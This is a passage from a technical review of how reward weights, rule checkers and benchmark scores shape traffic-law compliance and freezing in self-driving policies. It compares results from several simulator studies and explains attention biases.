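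*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the University of Freiburg, Bosch and New York University, includes a similar check. The researchers trained one network on ten adjustable weights and picked three settings, which they called aggressive, normal and cautious. The other traffic followed the Intelligent Driver Model, which sets a car's acceleration from its speed and its distance to the car ahead. The aggressive setting caused the most collisions, as intended. But the cautious setting was no safer than the normal one, and its ride was markedly less comfortable, because its low speed limit made it brake often and it kept adjusting its speed to preserve a very large gap.

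Cautious cars also obstructed other vehicles. Distelzweig and colleagues tested a conventional rule-based planner in difficult scenes, where it scored 8.4 out of 100 among cautious cars and 20.8 among aggressive ones. They explain that the yielding cars blocked the road and the planner could not negotiate its way past. A regulator who checked only whether each car drove carefully would miss this problem, because the delay lowers another vehicle's score.

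### A careful driver with no penalty for speeding

Rowe and colleagues built Gigapixel, a simulator for camera-based policies, with a reward that closely follows Gigaflow's. They publish the range they sample each weight from during training and the value they use afterwards, which they call the "careful-driver" setting. The table gives the terms closest to traffic rules.

| Term | Range in training | "Careful driver" |
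|---|---|---|
| Collision | 0 to 3 | 3 |
| Leaving the road | 0 to 3 | 3 |
| Running a red light | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| Driving against the lane direction | 0.00025 to 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Reversing | 0.00025 to 0.0075 | 0.005 |
| Exceeding the speed limit | 0 to 1 | 0 |

The careful driver has the highest value for the first four weights and zero for speeding. For speeding, the network therefore receives the same input as it did for simulated drivers who weren't penalized for it. Rowe and colleagues write that the setting selects "safe, rule-abiding behavior", but the table doesn't support this for speed.

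Even at full weight, the term would reflect the law poorly, because it sets the limit from the human driver's top speed in the recording, plus a tolerance of 1 to 5 metres per second, rather than from the road sign. The careful setting uses the largest tolerance, 18 km/h. The limit then becomes 78 km/h if the recorded driver reached 60 km/h in a 50 km/h zone, and 28 km/h if the driver spent the whole recording in a queue at 10 km/h, even if the queue clears.

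With a weight of 0 on the speeding penalty, the car will not necessarily speed. The simulator caps the cars' speed in training, as Gigaflow does, so the penalty may rarely have applied. But a real car has no such cap unless engineers build one. Rowe and colleagues evaluated the policy on HUGSIM, which rebuilds recorded streets in three dimensions, and on NAVSIM-v2, which scores planned paths over a few seconds. Neither score includes the speed limit, so these tests could not reveal a speeding problem. A company could reasonably leave speed to a separate limiter, but it would then have to say so and base its claim about speeding on tests of the limiter.

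The red-light weight in the table is only part of the penalty for running a red light. In Gigapixel's training, a car that runs one incurs that weight as a penalty and then stays stopped for the rest of the run, so it cannot reach its goal and earn the point for arriving. A driver with a weight of 0 therefore still has a strong reason to obey. This is probably good for safety, but it means that lowering the weight would change driving less than its range suggests.

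NAVSIM-v2 scores compliance with traffic lights, so it can be used to compare policies trained with a red-light penalty to policies that only copied human drivers. From ordinary starting positions, the simpler self-play policy and its copying counterpart both scored 99.3. When the benchmark shifted the starting position off the recorded path, the self-play policy scored 96.8 and the copying policy 98.7. In the more complex pair, the self-play policy scored slightly higher from the shifted positions, at 98.9 against 98.6. The highest available red-light weight therefore brought no consistent advantage over imitating human drivers, who mostly stop at red lights. The two kinds of policy differ in more than the penalty, so this is only rough evidence about the effect of the weight.

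Gigapixel also includes an example that resembles the van scene. When a car ahead slows and stops, the self-play policy slows down, edges out of its lane and passes, while the copying policy drives into the back of the stopped car. A competent driver would pass a parked van this way but would not pass the last car in a queue, and the reward has no term that distinguishes the two cases.

On the hardest HUGSIM scenes, where other vehicles try to cause a crash, the careful driver did worse than the policy that copied humans, scoring 21.6 against 32.5. Rowe and colleagues found from the recordings that the careful driver yielded to the attackers and often got stuck, while the other policy drove fast enough to escape. Across the whole benchmark, the careful driver's average speed when it crashed was 1.95 metres per second, against 5.27 for the other policy. I would not read its lower score on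 the hardest scenes simply as excessive caution, since few real drivers try to cause collisions, and a human might well stop for one who did.

### What went wrong in Tartu

Sisask and colleagues wanted to know whether Gigaflow's approach could produce a policy for real cars in Tartu. They trained on a detailed map of the city with 436 kilometres of lanes, using a similar reward with random weights for each car. Their networks were about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's. The Transformer, which they studied most closely, trained on 57 years of simulated driving, compared with 9,500 years for Gigaflow's policy. For testing, they set every penalty weight to the highest value used in training.

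The results in CARLA were far worse than Gigaflow's. The Transformer's driving scores ranged from 17 to 29, and its red-light violation rate from 2.2 to 3.7. The study is valuable because the researchers then watched the failures and looked for causes.

| Failure | How often | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Drove round the end of a red stop line | 16% of 110 red-light violations | The penalty covered only one lane |
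| Was past the line when the light turned red | 84% of the same 110 | Training and test defined a violation differently |
| Did not stop at a stop sign, with nobody to give way to | 62% of 117 stop-sign violations | No penalty for passing the sign |
| Stopped to give way, but before or after the sign | 24% of the same 117 | No penalty for passing the sign |
| Did not stop, and created a danger | 14% of the same 117 | Unclear |
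| Left the planned route | 45% of scenarios | Often, stopped vehicles in the way |
| Got stuck | 17% of scenarios | Stand-offs with other cars; unfamiliar tight turns |

Only the first row clearly shows a policy exploiting a rule weight, and the published weights show why this could improve its score. At the test settings, the penalty is 1 point for crossing the line at a red light and 0.025 points per tenth of a second, or 0.25 per second, for driving against the lane direction. A car that swings into the oncoming lane for two seconds to get round the line loses 0.5 points, half as much as it would by driving straight over. The detour has the smaller penalty if it takes less than four seconds. Whether it also beats waiting depends on the length of the light and the discount factor.

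An engineer could close this loophole by doubling the penalty for driving in the oncoming lane, but the same penalty applies when the car passes the van. The car already loses 1.25 points in a five-second pass, as much as it earns from five waypoints under this reward. Doubling the penalty would raise the loss to 2.5 points, or ten waypoints. The car would then obey the law more often at traffic lights, but it would also be more likely to stay behind the van.

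Sisask and colleagues suggest a better repair, an extra penalty for driving through a junction while the light is red. The penalty applies whichever lane the car uses and does not affect the van. It would need careful wording because a car that enters on green may still be in the junction when the light changes.

In the second row, the policy was trained on one definition of a red-light violation and scored on another. The training penalty applied if any part of the car was over the stop line while the light was red. CARLA records a violation if the car has not fully entered the junction when the light turns red, even if it has already crossed the line. No weight could have fixed this, because the penalty applied to the wrong event. About 92 of the 110 violations came from this mismatch, so the total greatly overstates how recklessly the policy drove.

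As far as Sisask and colleagues can tell, Gigaflow models traffic lights and penalises red-light running in nearly the same way, yet its policy committed very few violations. By the same arithmetic as before, a detour through the oncoming lane would have incurred little penalty there too. Gigaflow's policy trained for much longer and on versions of CARLA's own maps, and its stop lines may differ in some detail that the paper omits. Any of these could explain the difference, but the published evidence does not show which.

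### Rules that nobody put a number on

The stop-sign failures occurred because the researchers left out a stop-sign penalty, since their map did not distinguish stop signs from give-way signs. A penalty would probably have prevented most of these failures, but it would also have caused needless stops at every give-way sign until someone corrected the map. The dangerous 14 per cent are harder to explain this way, because the collision penalty was at its maximum and should have been enough to make the car stop.

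To test whether the policy used stop lines, the researchers set up 63 scenes in which one car approached a junction on a main road and another approached from a side road with a stop line. No cars collided, but in 59 per cent of the scenes the car on the main road gave way even though it had priority. When the researchers hid the stop lines from the policy, its behaviour changed in only one scene. The cars had learned to share the junction safely with almost no reliance on the stop lines.

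At pedestrian crossings, the car stopped in 39 per cent of the 64 scenes where a pedestrian was waiting at the kerb. When a pedestrian was already walking across, it drove in front of them in 15 per cent of scenes and passed behind them in most of the others. The researchers count passing behind as yielding. The reward had no term for giving way to pedestrians.

The policy learned one rule, turning from the correct lane, without a specific penalty for breaking it. In 127 of 128 scenes where the car started in the wrong lane for a turn, it moved to the correct lane first. Obeying this rule also reduces the risk of a collision, because the car doesn't turn across another lane. At a junction, cars can avoid a collision as long as one of them gives way, and the law's choice of which one is partly a convention. Copies of one policy can therefore settle on a different convention without being penalized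 in training.

### Why the cars got stuck

The Tartu policy got stuck on unfamiliar tight turns and in stand-offs with oncoming vehicles where neither side gave way, and rule weights are not the obvious cause of either problem. In the stand-offs, a copy of the policy might have given way, but CARLA's scripted cars did not. Sisask and colleagues conclude that their policies rely too heavily on other drivers' cooperation.

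The weights may still have contributed, because edging forward in a stand-off has the lowest expected reward when the collision weight is highest. Reward conditioning lets an engineer check whether they did without retraining, by lowering the collision weight and replaying the scenes where the car got stuck. If the car then moves, the weight was keeping it stopped, but if it stays stopped at every setting, the problem is in what it learned about roads or other drivers. The researchers tested with one fixed set of weights, so their results cannot distinguish between these causes.

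Other evidence supports the cooperation explanation. Distelzweig and colleagues trained policies by self-play with fixed weights and tested them at intervals over 100 billion steps. The policy with the simplest reward caused almost no collisions when driving among copies of itself, but about ten times as many among cars following the Intelligent Driver Model. Further training did not steadily reduce collisions among those cars. A more elaborate reward, with terms for comfort and lane position, widened the gap.

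They think Gigaflow's random weights address this well because they produce simulated drivers who behave differently. But the Tartu policy also trained with random weights and still relied too much on unfamiliar drivers. Varying the weights may help only with far more training, or it may produce drivers who differ in how strongly they avoid collisions but share the same habits about who goes first.

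Distelzweig and colleagues say the approach has two drawbacks: it needs an enormous amount of simulated driving, and it still requires design work. The engineer has to choose a range from which to draw each weight instead of a single value. The Gigapixel and Tartu rewards illustrate the second problem, since their ranges come largely from Gigaflow and not from any analysis of the law.

### Does one adjustable policy drive worse than a fixed one?

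A network that has to drive well under thousands of sets of weights might drive less well under each. Marvi, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) call this loss the "diversity tax" in *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies*. They trained an ordinary self-play policy and an adjustable, Gigaflow-style one with the same architecture, then tested both on 10,000 held-out scenes from Waymo's recordings. A car succeeded if it reached its goal without a collision. The ordinary policy succeeded 99.29 per cent of the time and the adjustable one 94.70 per cent. The adjustable policy collided more than twice as often and left the road about five times as often. Its success rate was also lower on two other datasets, by 6 and 9 percentage points.

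Marvi and colleagues argue that the different weights force one network to represent incompatible aims. In their own method, half the cars earn extra reward for making their neighbours uncertain. This method also uses an adjustable input but keeps the driving reward fixed, and it scored 99.41 per cent. This suggests that the problem comes from varying the reward, not from the extra input.

The comparison is weak evidence against Gigaflow because the adjustable policy it tested was a small reproduction, used as a baseline for a competing method. The reproduction trained on 1.5 billion steps, while Gigaflow used about a trillion, and a network that must learn many driving styles plausibly needs more training than one that learns a single style. At full scale, Gigaflow's adjustable policy beat systems built for each benchmark. The performance penalty for adjustability may therefore be minor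 at Apple's scale, though it is a serious concern for a team with one graphics processor.

It also provides little evidence about traffic law, because the three adjustable weights covered only reaching the goal, collisions and leaving the road. A policy can score above 99 per cent on this test while driving on the wrong side of the road. Marvi and colleagues acknowledge that even their best policy may not follow lane-keeping or right-of-way rules, because the reward omits them.

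### Thirty minutes of human driving in place of the weights

In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) object to tuning reward terms at all. They consider Gigaflow's nine terms brittle and laborious to design, and propose learning considerate driving from human data instead. Their reward gives 1 point for reaching the goal, subtracts 1 for a collision or leaving the road, and has no other terms.

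The human element comes in two steps. First, the team trains a small network to copy a short sample of recorded driving. Then it freezes that network and trains a new policy by self-play, with a penalty for acting differently from the copy:

training loss = self-play loss + λ × (difference from the human copy)

The difference is a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, calculated during training in the situations the new policy gets into. The copy alone would drive poorly, having been trained on so little data. Its only role is to steer the policy towards human habits when several ways of driving would earn the same reward.

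With 30 minutes of recordings, the policy caused a collision in 0.7 per cent of scenes where the other vehicles replayed human driving. The rate was 2.1 per cent for plain self-play and 1.6 per cent for an imitation system that had 52 days of recordings. In one example, the plain self-play policy drives through a narrow gap, while the policy with 30 minutes of recordings waits for the other vehicles to pass. Training took 15 hours on a single consumer graphics card.

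The benefit is narrower than it appears from these figures. The share of scenes in which the car left the road rose from 0.6 to 1.4 per cent, and the overall success rate rose only from 96.7 to 96.8 per cent. The recorded vehicles also could not react to the car, so the test shows that the policy fits in around human movements but not that people would find it easy to share the road with.

A more basic limitation of the method for making cars lawful is that the reward has no term for traffic law. The cars can learn to obey the law only from the recorded drivers, who sometimes break it. Half an hour of driving may contain very few examples of how to apply a rare rule, such as what to do when a van blocks a lane beside a solid line. And if a company found its cars rolling through stop signs, it would have no stop-sign weight to raise. It could raise λ, but that would make the cars more like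 the recorded drivers in every respect, and those drivers may roll through stop signs too.

Sisask and colleagues plan to combine the two approaches. They would add penalties for rules that a program can check, such as the ban on entering a junction on red. They have not found a general way to compute whether a car gave way at a line, so they have no event to attach a weight to. For that rule, they would use recordings of human drivers.

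## Experiments that score driving against written rules

The self-play rewards cover only a few traffic rules. Other researchers start from written rules, build a checker or a penalty for each, and train a policy on the results. A test has to measure both compliance and progress to show that this makes cars more lawful without leaving them stuck, but most of these experiments measure only one.

### The Highway Code study

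Dagda and colleagues trained a policy on their three Highway Code checks, which cover safe speed, following distance and giving way. In the first stage, a vision-language model learned from about 20,000 simulator images to copy the throttle and steering of an automated expert. In the second stage, a program sampled four actions for each scene. Each action's reward was its average score on the checks that applied (−1 or +1 each), plus the small bonus for passes, minus the squared distance from the expert's action. Training then made actions more likely if their reward was above the average of the four.

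The team compared three optimisation methods that turn the four scores into a training signal in different ways. GRPO subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. GDPO does this separately for the rule reward and the expert penalty. Dr. GRPO only subtracts the average.

The choice between GRPO and Dr. GRPO works like a hidden penalty weight. Suppose only one of four candidates gives way to a pedestrian in one scene, scoring 1.05 while the others score −1. In a second scene, all four obey every rule, and their scores differ in steps of 0.01 because some match the expert more closely. Under Dr. GRPO, the best candidate gets a signal of about 1.5 in the first scene and 0.015 in the second. Under GRPO, the signals are about 1.7 and 1.3, so training pushes the policy almost as hard to copy the expert slightly better as to give way to the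 pedestrian.

The test used about 3,600 images that the policy had not trained on. In the table, a score of −1 means the policy failed a check every time the check applied, and +1 means it passed every time.

| | Copying only | GRPO | GDPO | Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall pass rate | 92.9% | 97.3% | 97.4% | 97.6% |
| Speed score | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Following-distance score | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
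| Giving-way score | −1.00 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 1.00 |

The three methods' overall pass rates are too close to rank, since each varied by about half a point between training runs. Dr. GRPO did better at giving way, but it also left out a term that kept the other two methods close to the copying policy, so the hidden weight may not explain the improvement.

The giving-way result accounts for little of the overall gain, even though the copying policy never began the required braking. If the overall pass rate pools all the checks, the scores imply that only about 1 per cent of them concerned giving way, so fixing every one of those failures would add about one point. Better speed compliance added about three. Much of the speed problem was on icy roads, where the copying policy passed 43.6 per cent of the time and the retrained policies always passed.

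The test also favours the method in one respect, because the same checker supplied the training reward and graded the results. If the checker's vision-language model overlooks a pedestrian, a policy that drives on passes in both training and the test.

The baseline copying policy was also weak, with an average throttle error of 47 per cent of the full range. The second stage cut this error to about 20 per cent, so it taught the policy to copy the expert better as well as to follow the rules. The team did not run that stage with the expert penalty alone, which would have separated the two effects.

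### Leaving out one rule at a time

Dagda and colleagues retrained the Dr. GRPO policy with each rule removed in turn from the reward. The table shows how often each version broke each rule.

| Reward | Giving way | Speed | Following distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three rules | 0.0% | 0.1% | 5.9% |
| Without giving way | 6.1% | 0.2% | 5.5% |
| Without speed | 5.4% | 0.2% | 5.7% |
| Without following distance | 4.4% | 0.1% | 8.0% |

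They conclude that each rule mainly teaches the behaviour it covers. The last column supports this for following distance, but the first column does not for giving way, because removing the speed rule caused almost as many failures to give way as removing the giving-way rule. If these rates count only the scenes where a check applies, a policy with no reward for giving way still gave way about 94 per cent of the time.

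A general tendency to brake could explain this, since a car that brakes often will pass the giving-way check whether or not it has responded to the pedestrian. When driving straight, the Dr. GRPO policy braked in 38.7 per cent of cases, compared with about 30 per cent for the other two methods, and accelerated in 4 per cent, compared with about 10 per cent.

The offline test, in which the policy predicts its next five actions from a recorded image, cannot show whether the extra braking was needless. The team did not measure progress, and a policy that braked at every image would pass the speed and giving-way checks almost every time. The team also removed repeated images of the stationary car from the data, which left few examples of the situation a stuck car is in.

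### Motorway rules as rewards

Researchers at the Technical University of Munich have worked on German motorway rules for several years. In *Learning to Obey Traffic Rules using Constrained Policy Optimization* (2022), Wang, Pillmayer and Althoff trained driving policies with traffic rules as constraints. They tested the policies on highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways, and reported that the policies learned to reach a goal area while following the rules.

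Huang and colleagues used the same recordings but put the rules into the reward through robustness values, which measure how far a car is from breaking a rule. A network learns to predict future reward, and a conventional planner uses the prediction to choose a path. They trained a separate network for each of three rules, covering safe distance, no-overtaking signs and driving faster than traffic to the left. In the reward, robustness had a weight of 10 and progress had a weight of 8.

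The progress term was added to fix a flaw in the original reward, which gave nothing for arriving. The network's predictions fell as the car approached its destination, because fewer steps remained in which to collect reward. A planner following those predictions would have favored staying away from the destination. Any reward given for each moment of compliance has this flaw, since a longer journey contains more such moments.

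The evidence that the finished system works is thin. The team selected 100 recorded scenes and added a no-overtaking sign to each, because the recordings had none. With a sign 300 metres along the road, a planner without the network began to rate the left lane lower about 50 metres before the sign. The network's rating began to fall about 70 metres before the sign, and fell earlier in the left lane than in the right. Responding earlier is the right behaviour, but at 90 km/h the extra 20 metres adds less than a second.

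For the safe-distance rule, the average reward per drive dropped from about 300 to 150 early in training and stayed there. The researchers suggest that overfitting may be the cause. They present training curves and maps of predicted values but no violation or arrival rates, so the experiment does not establish that the cars broke fewer rules or kept moving.

### Training a car to cross the solid line

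In *Informed Reinforcement Learning for Situation-Aware Traffic Rule Exceptions*, Bogdoll, Qin and colleagues (2024) studied almost exactly the van problem. German law generally forbids crossing a solid line but makes an exception when something blocks the lane. The team built 1,000 scenes in CARLA, each with an 80-metre path and an object in the way, and used 800 for training.

One experiment used the idea of ranked rules from rulebooks but turned the ranking back into weights. The reward includes penalties for colliding, leaving the lane and leaving the road. When the car approaches an obstacle, the program multiplies the lane and road penalties by 0.1 and keeps the collision penalty at full strength. The car earns 60 points for reaching the end of the path in the correct lane and 10 for reaching it in the wrong lane.

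The lane penalty grows with the distance travelled. With distance in metres and before any further scaling, the penalty for driving 30 metres in the oncoming lane would be 30 points normally and 3 under the exception. Passing the obstacle scores higher than staying behind it with or without the exception, so the exception may not have mattered much to the decision. The exception also divides the penalty for leaving the road by ten, although a blocked lane does not make it lawful to drive along the pavement.

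Policies that controlled acceleration and steering directly rarely finished, and the scene-dependent reward made no clear difference to them. Policies that chose a planned path did much better, and the scene-dependent reward improved their results further. But the planned paths all had the same target speed, so the policy chose only how far to move sideways, not whether to wait. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from removing the option of standing still, which incurs no lane or speed penalty under this reward.

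Most of the remaining failures happened because the car returned to its own lane too early. The team measured progress by the distance covered and whether the car finished, but showed compliance only for a few example drives. The simulator also signalled to the program when the exception applied. The experiment shows that a policy can learn to go round an obstacle when the reward allows it, but did not test whether the same policy would stay behind a queue.

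### One point off for any offence

*MindDrive* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested rule penalties in closed loop. Its policy chooses among seven speed decisions, such as "slow down", and six path decisions, such as "change lane left", and a second network turns these decisions into a path. The policy first learned to copy recorded driving, then trained by reinforcement learning in the CARLA simulator. It gained 1 point for reaching the destination and lost 1 point for any listed offence, which also ended the drive.

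The team added the penalties one at a time and tested each version on Bench2Drive's 220 routes. The success rate is the share of routes the car completed within the time limit, and the last three columns are scores for particular skills.

| Penalties in the reward | Success rate | Overtaking | Merging | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (copying only) | 49.3% | 66.7% | 30.3% | 56.9% |
| Collision | 50.7% | 71.1% | 28.0% | 56.9% |
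| + red light | 51.5% | 57.8% | 31.4% | 58.4% |
| + leaving the road or route | 51.9% | 73.3% | 27.6% | 57.4% |
| + stop sign | 55.1% | 75.6% | 32.9% | 57.9% |

The stop-sign penalty brought the largest single gain in success rate, from 51.85 to 55.09 per cent. The traffic-sign score rose by only half a point, while the merging score rose by more than five points. Fu and colleagues explain that some merging scenes contain stop signs and that the penalty helped the policy learn when to choose "stop".

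When the red-light penalty was added, the overtaking score fell from 71.1 to 57.8 per cent, which the team attributes to conflicting reward signals. The percentages are consistent with a set of 45 overtaking routes, so the drop amounts to six routes, and the score recovered once the next penalty was added. The penalty for one rule appears to have disturbed a different manoeuvre, though a difference of six routes could also be chance.

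The reward itself does not encourage caution. Standing still scores 0, so by the freezing calculation a car that must either go or stay put for good should go whenever the chance of an offence is below 50 per cent. Hitting a pedestrian also carries the same penalty as failing to stop at a sign. The policy still drove reasonably well, probably largely because of the copying stage, and a further term kept its decisions close to those it had learned there.

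Fu and colleagues trained on 44 of the routes they later used for testing. On the other routes, success still rose from 54.7 to 59.4 per cent, so the policy had not simply memorised the training routes. But after five rounds of training instead of two, the success rate fell to 45.1 per cent, below that of the copying policy.

### A penalty for needless stops

Braoui, Bouali and Farhi (2026) penalize excessive caution in *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving*. Passengers can ask their simulated car to drive fast, drive comfortably or stop. In the two driving modes, the car loses 10 points for running a red light, failing to yield at a pedestrian crossing or stopping without a reason. It earns 2 points for a correct stop and loses 50 for a collision.

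An earlier version of the reward penalised the car for not braking within a set distance of a red light or crossing. The car stopped too early when that distance was long, and learned to break the rule without incurring the penalty when it was shorter. The team replaced the threshold with an imaginary vehicle that appears at the stop line whenever the light is yellow or red or a pedestrian is crossing. The car then approaches the line as it would a stationary car.

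Equal penalties work only if the car knows whether it has to stop. Suppose it is unsure. In fast mode, driving at the speed limit earns 3 points per step, even while the car is breaking another rule. If q is the probability that the law requires a stop, and we ignore collisions and later rewards, stopping scores better when:

2q − 10(1 − q) > 3 − 10q

This holds only when q is above about 59 per cent, so a car that was 40 per cent sure that a pedestrian was stepping out would drive on. The collision penalty would lower the threshold, but a careful driver would stop at a probability much lower than 59 per cent. The problem doesn't arise in the experiment, because the simulator supplies the state of the lights and the distance to any crossing pedestrian, but it would arise with real cameras.

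The reward for correct stops also has a flaw. In comfort mode, the car earns 1.5 points per step for driving at the speed limit on an empty road and 2 for waiting at a red light, so it could gain by dawdling until a light turned red.

Neither driving mode had a collision in its 25 test runs on a road with one lane in each direction. Average speeds were 4.5 metres per second in fast mode and 4.4 in comfort mode. Braoui and colleagues did not count red lights run or needless stops, so their results do not show whether the penalty had its intended effect.

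### How Nuro reduced standstills

The self-driving company Nuro published an unusually direct measure of cars getting stuck in *CIMRL* (Booher, Rohanimanesh and colleagues, 2024). The paper describes a policy that chooses among candidate plans instead of generating its own. One network estimates each plan's progress, and another estimates its risk. The system discards every plan above a risk threshold and picks from the rest mainly by progress. If none remain, a second policy, trained only to reduce risk, takes over.

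The team tested it on 30,000 difficult scenes and reported the results relative to a policy that only copied human drivers, setting that policy's figures at 100.

| Method | Collisions | Stuck |
|---|---|---|
| Copying only | 100 | 100 |
| CIMRL, choosing among copied plans | 82.2 | 54.5 |
| CIMRL, with hand-designed plans added | 87.6 | 17.0 |

Choosing plans by their long-term results reduced both problems. Adding plans from a conventional planner then cut standstills by another two thirds but led to a few more collisions. This suggests that a lack of suitable plans can cause freezing, as well as the weights and the predictions. If none of the candidate plans goes round the van, the car will stay behind it however the engineers set the reward.

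Booher and colleagues also give two examples on Nuro's website. In one, the car avoids getting stuck in the middle of a T-junction when there is no room ahead. In the other, it creeps forward before crossing a road where the traffic does not stop, much as a human driver would.

Nuro reported no absolute rates, so a reader cannot tell how often the cars got stuck to begin with. The other vehicles in the test did not react to the car, which the team says can cause collisions even when the policy drives well. The study is good evidence that a company can reduce standstills and collisions together, but not that the cars became more lawful, because Nuro did not score compliance with traffic law.

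### Benchmarks that multiply and benchmarks that zero

The scores that researchers use for testing also contain trade-offs. Bench2Drive multiplies the percentage of the route that a car completes by a factor below 1 for each infraction. If the factor for running a red light is 0.70, a car that finishes the route after running one light scores 70, and a car that runs two scores 49. The first offence deducts 30 points and the second deducts 21, so each further offence lowers the score by less. A car that obeys every rule but stops permanently halfway scores 50, less than the car that ran one light.

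*TrafficSignBench* (Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter score. A drive counts as a success only if the car obeys the sign under test and reaches its destination, and anything else scores zero. This is a sensible test because a car can't pass by obeying the sign but standing still, or by breaking the rule to reach its destination. It would make a poor reward, because once the car had broken the rule, driving well for the rest of the journey would not raise its score.

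Some training rewards closely resemble multiplicative scores. *Generative Planning for Temporally Coordinated Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a CARLA reward that deducts 30 per cent of the reward earned so far, up to 20 points, for running a red light. If each metre earns a point, the penalty is 3 points after 10 metres, 20 points after 100 metres, and zero at the very start of the drive.

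*CaRL* (2025) rewards the car only for completing the route. The program reduces this reward by a factor while the car is breaking a lesser rule, such as the speed limit, and ends the drive after a major infraction, such as a collision. The reward is never negative, so moving off never scores worse than standing still forever, which removes one cause of freezing. But the collision penalty C in the freezing formula is then zero, so a car that has no better opportunity ahead should accept any risk short of a certain crash. The factor also has no effect on a car that is standing where it shouldn't, because a stationary car earns no reward for the factor to reduce.

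On TrafficSignBench, CaRL had the highest driving score of the standard planners and reached its destination most often, in 73.7 per cent of drives. Yet it obeyed the sign and arrived in only 2.9 per cent, the lowest figure of all. A policy can therefore score highly on driving while disregarding signs almost completely. These results don't prove that a policy inherits distortions from its reward, because the standard planners had no explicit access to the rules on the signs. CaRL could not have obeyed many of them whatever its reward.

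### When compliance and progress rose together

Smirnova and colleagues wrote checkers for 34 signs, including speed limits, no-entry signs and signs that direct drivers round an obstacle. They built the test scenes so that a car had to make a decision to comply. In the routing scenes, for instance, the shortest route to the destination was prohibited.

They then added hand-written constraints, such as hard braking before a stop line, to eight otherwise unchanged planners. They also retrained one planner, PlanT-2, on drives in which the constrained planners had obeyed the sign and reached the destination. The table shows four of the eight planners, each with and without the constraints, and the retrained policy.

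| Planner | Arrived, before | Arrived, after | Obeyed and arrived, before | Obeyed and arrived, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent Driver Model | 66.4% | 79.2% | 7.2% | 76.9% |
| PPO | 67.9% | 79.6% | 3.2% | 77.4% |
| CaRL | 73.7% | 81.3% | 2.9% | 80.0% |
| PlanT-2, with constraints | 56.1% | 70.7% | 5.9% | 67.3% |
| PlanT-2, retrained | 56.1% | 74.8% | 5.9% | 72.3% |

All eight planners arrived more often with the constraints, probably in part because breaking these rules often led to a crash. The constrained planners collided less, and so did the retrained policy, whose collision rate fell from 43.3 to 12.0 per cent. The benchmark's efficiency score also fell in every case, so the cars probably drove more slowly.

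When the researchers replaced the signs in the retrained policy's input with anonymous objects, its rate of obeying and arriving fell from 72.8 to 15.4 per cent on a sample of the scenes, so its compliance did not come simply from caution. The Highway Code study has no comparable test. The choice of training drives probably also helped keep the policy from complying through caution alone. Every example had to pass the rule check and reach the destination, so none showed a car that obeyed the law by staying put.

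The policy still obeyed the sign but failed to arrive in 24.7 per cent of drives, and broke the rule in only 3.4 per cent. Not all of the drives that obeyed the sign but failed to arrive ended in a standstill. For one sign in the routing scenes, the policy always complied but reached its destination only 36 per cent of the time, and in the other drives it crashed or left the road. The benchmark also gives planners the signs as data instead of images, so they can't misread them, and it mostly tests one rule at a time, which avoids most conflicts between rules.

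TrafficSignBench best supports the claim that explicit rules can improve compliance without reducing progress, if progress means reaching the destination regardless of how long it takes. MindDrive supports the claim more weakly, because its success rate rose as the team added penalties but its traffic-sign score barely changed. The Highway Code study supports only the claim that rules can improve compliance, because a policy that never finished a journey could have achieved the same pass rate.

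## Evidence from inside the network: attention and bias terms

An attention bias only changes how much each part of the scene contributes to the decision, whereas penalties, limits and rankings apply to what the car does. Because engineers can apply a bias to one region of the road, such as the oncoming lane, it is easy to mistake for a rule about that region.

### How attention works

A Transformer represents each element of a scene, such as a vehicle, a stretch of lane or a patch of camera image, as a list of numbers called a token. Each layer of the network updates every token by mixing in information from the others, and attention sets the proportions of the mix. For each token, the network computes a query, which works roughly like a search term, a key, which works like a label, and a value, which is the information to pass on. The better one token's query matches another's key, the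 more of that other token's value goes into the mix. In full:

attention = softmax(QK^T / √d + B) × V

Q, K and V contain all the queries, keys and values, and QK^T is a table of scores for how well each query matches each key. Dividing by √d, where d is the length of a key, keeps the scores in a workable range. B is the bias, a second table of numbers added to the scores. Softmax then turns the scores for each query into weights that add up to 1:

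weight of a region = e^(its score) / sum of e^(score) over all regions

Suppose the car behind the van draws on only two regions, its own lane and the oncoming lane, and both have a score of 0. Each then has a weight of 1 / (1 + 1), or 0.5. Adding 1.386 to the score of the oncoming lane multiplies its term by about 4, because e^1.386 is about 4. Its weight rises to 4 / (4 + 1), or 0.8, and the weight of the car's own lane falls to 0.2. A bias of minus infinity, which engineers call a mask, makes the term zero, so the oncoming lane gets a weight of 0.

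The same bias has a much smaller effect in a realistic network. Among 280 tokens with equal scores, adding 1.386 to one token's score raises its weight from 0.36 to 1.4 per cent. If the network has learned to score the car's own lane 5 points above the oncoming one, the bias raises the oncoming lane's weight only from 0.7 to 2.6 per cent. A network trained with a finite bias can also learn scores that cancel it. It cannot cancel a mask, but the mask must be applied in every layer. Otherwise, another token may pick up information about the hidden region in one layer and pass it on in the next.

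### Hiding a lane does not forbid it

If an engineer masks the oncoming lane throughout the network to keep the car out of it, the car can still steer into that lane, because the mask only removes information about what is there. A region term in the reward keeps that information available to the policy and reduces its reward for entering the lane.

If the engineer adds the mask after training, the network receives no information about oncoming vehicles. The policy may then respond much as it would to an empty lane, in which case the car pulls out in front of a lorry.

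If the mask is in place during training and nothing else in the scene reveals the oncoming traffic, the policy can learn only the average risk of pulling out. Suppose, as in the earlier freezing calculation, that the car pulls out if the risk is below 1 per cent. In a busy simulated district where 5 per cent of blind passes end in a collision, the car stays behind every van, even on an empty road. In a quiet district where only 0.5 per cent do, it passes every van, even with a bus coming. Changing the penalty weight would only switch the car from one of these behaviours to the other.

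Increasing a policy's attention to a traffic light or sign can improve compliance if the policy has already learned to comply in training. *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a planner that learns to recognise traffic lights and signs and feeds that information into its planning layers. In one example, it plans to stay closer to a standstill at a red light than comparable planners do, then to speed up after the light turns green. The extra information is useful there because the recorded drivers stopped at the light.

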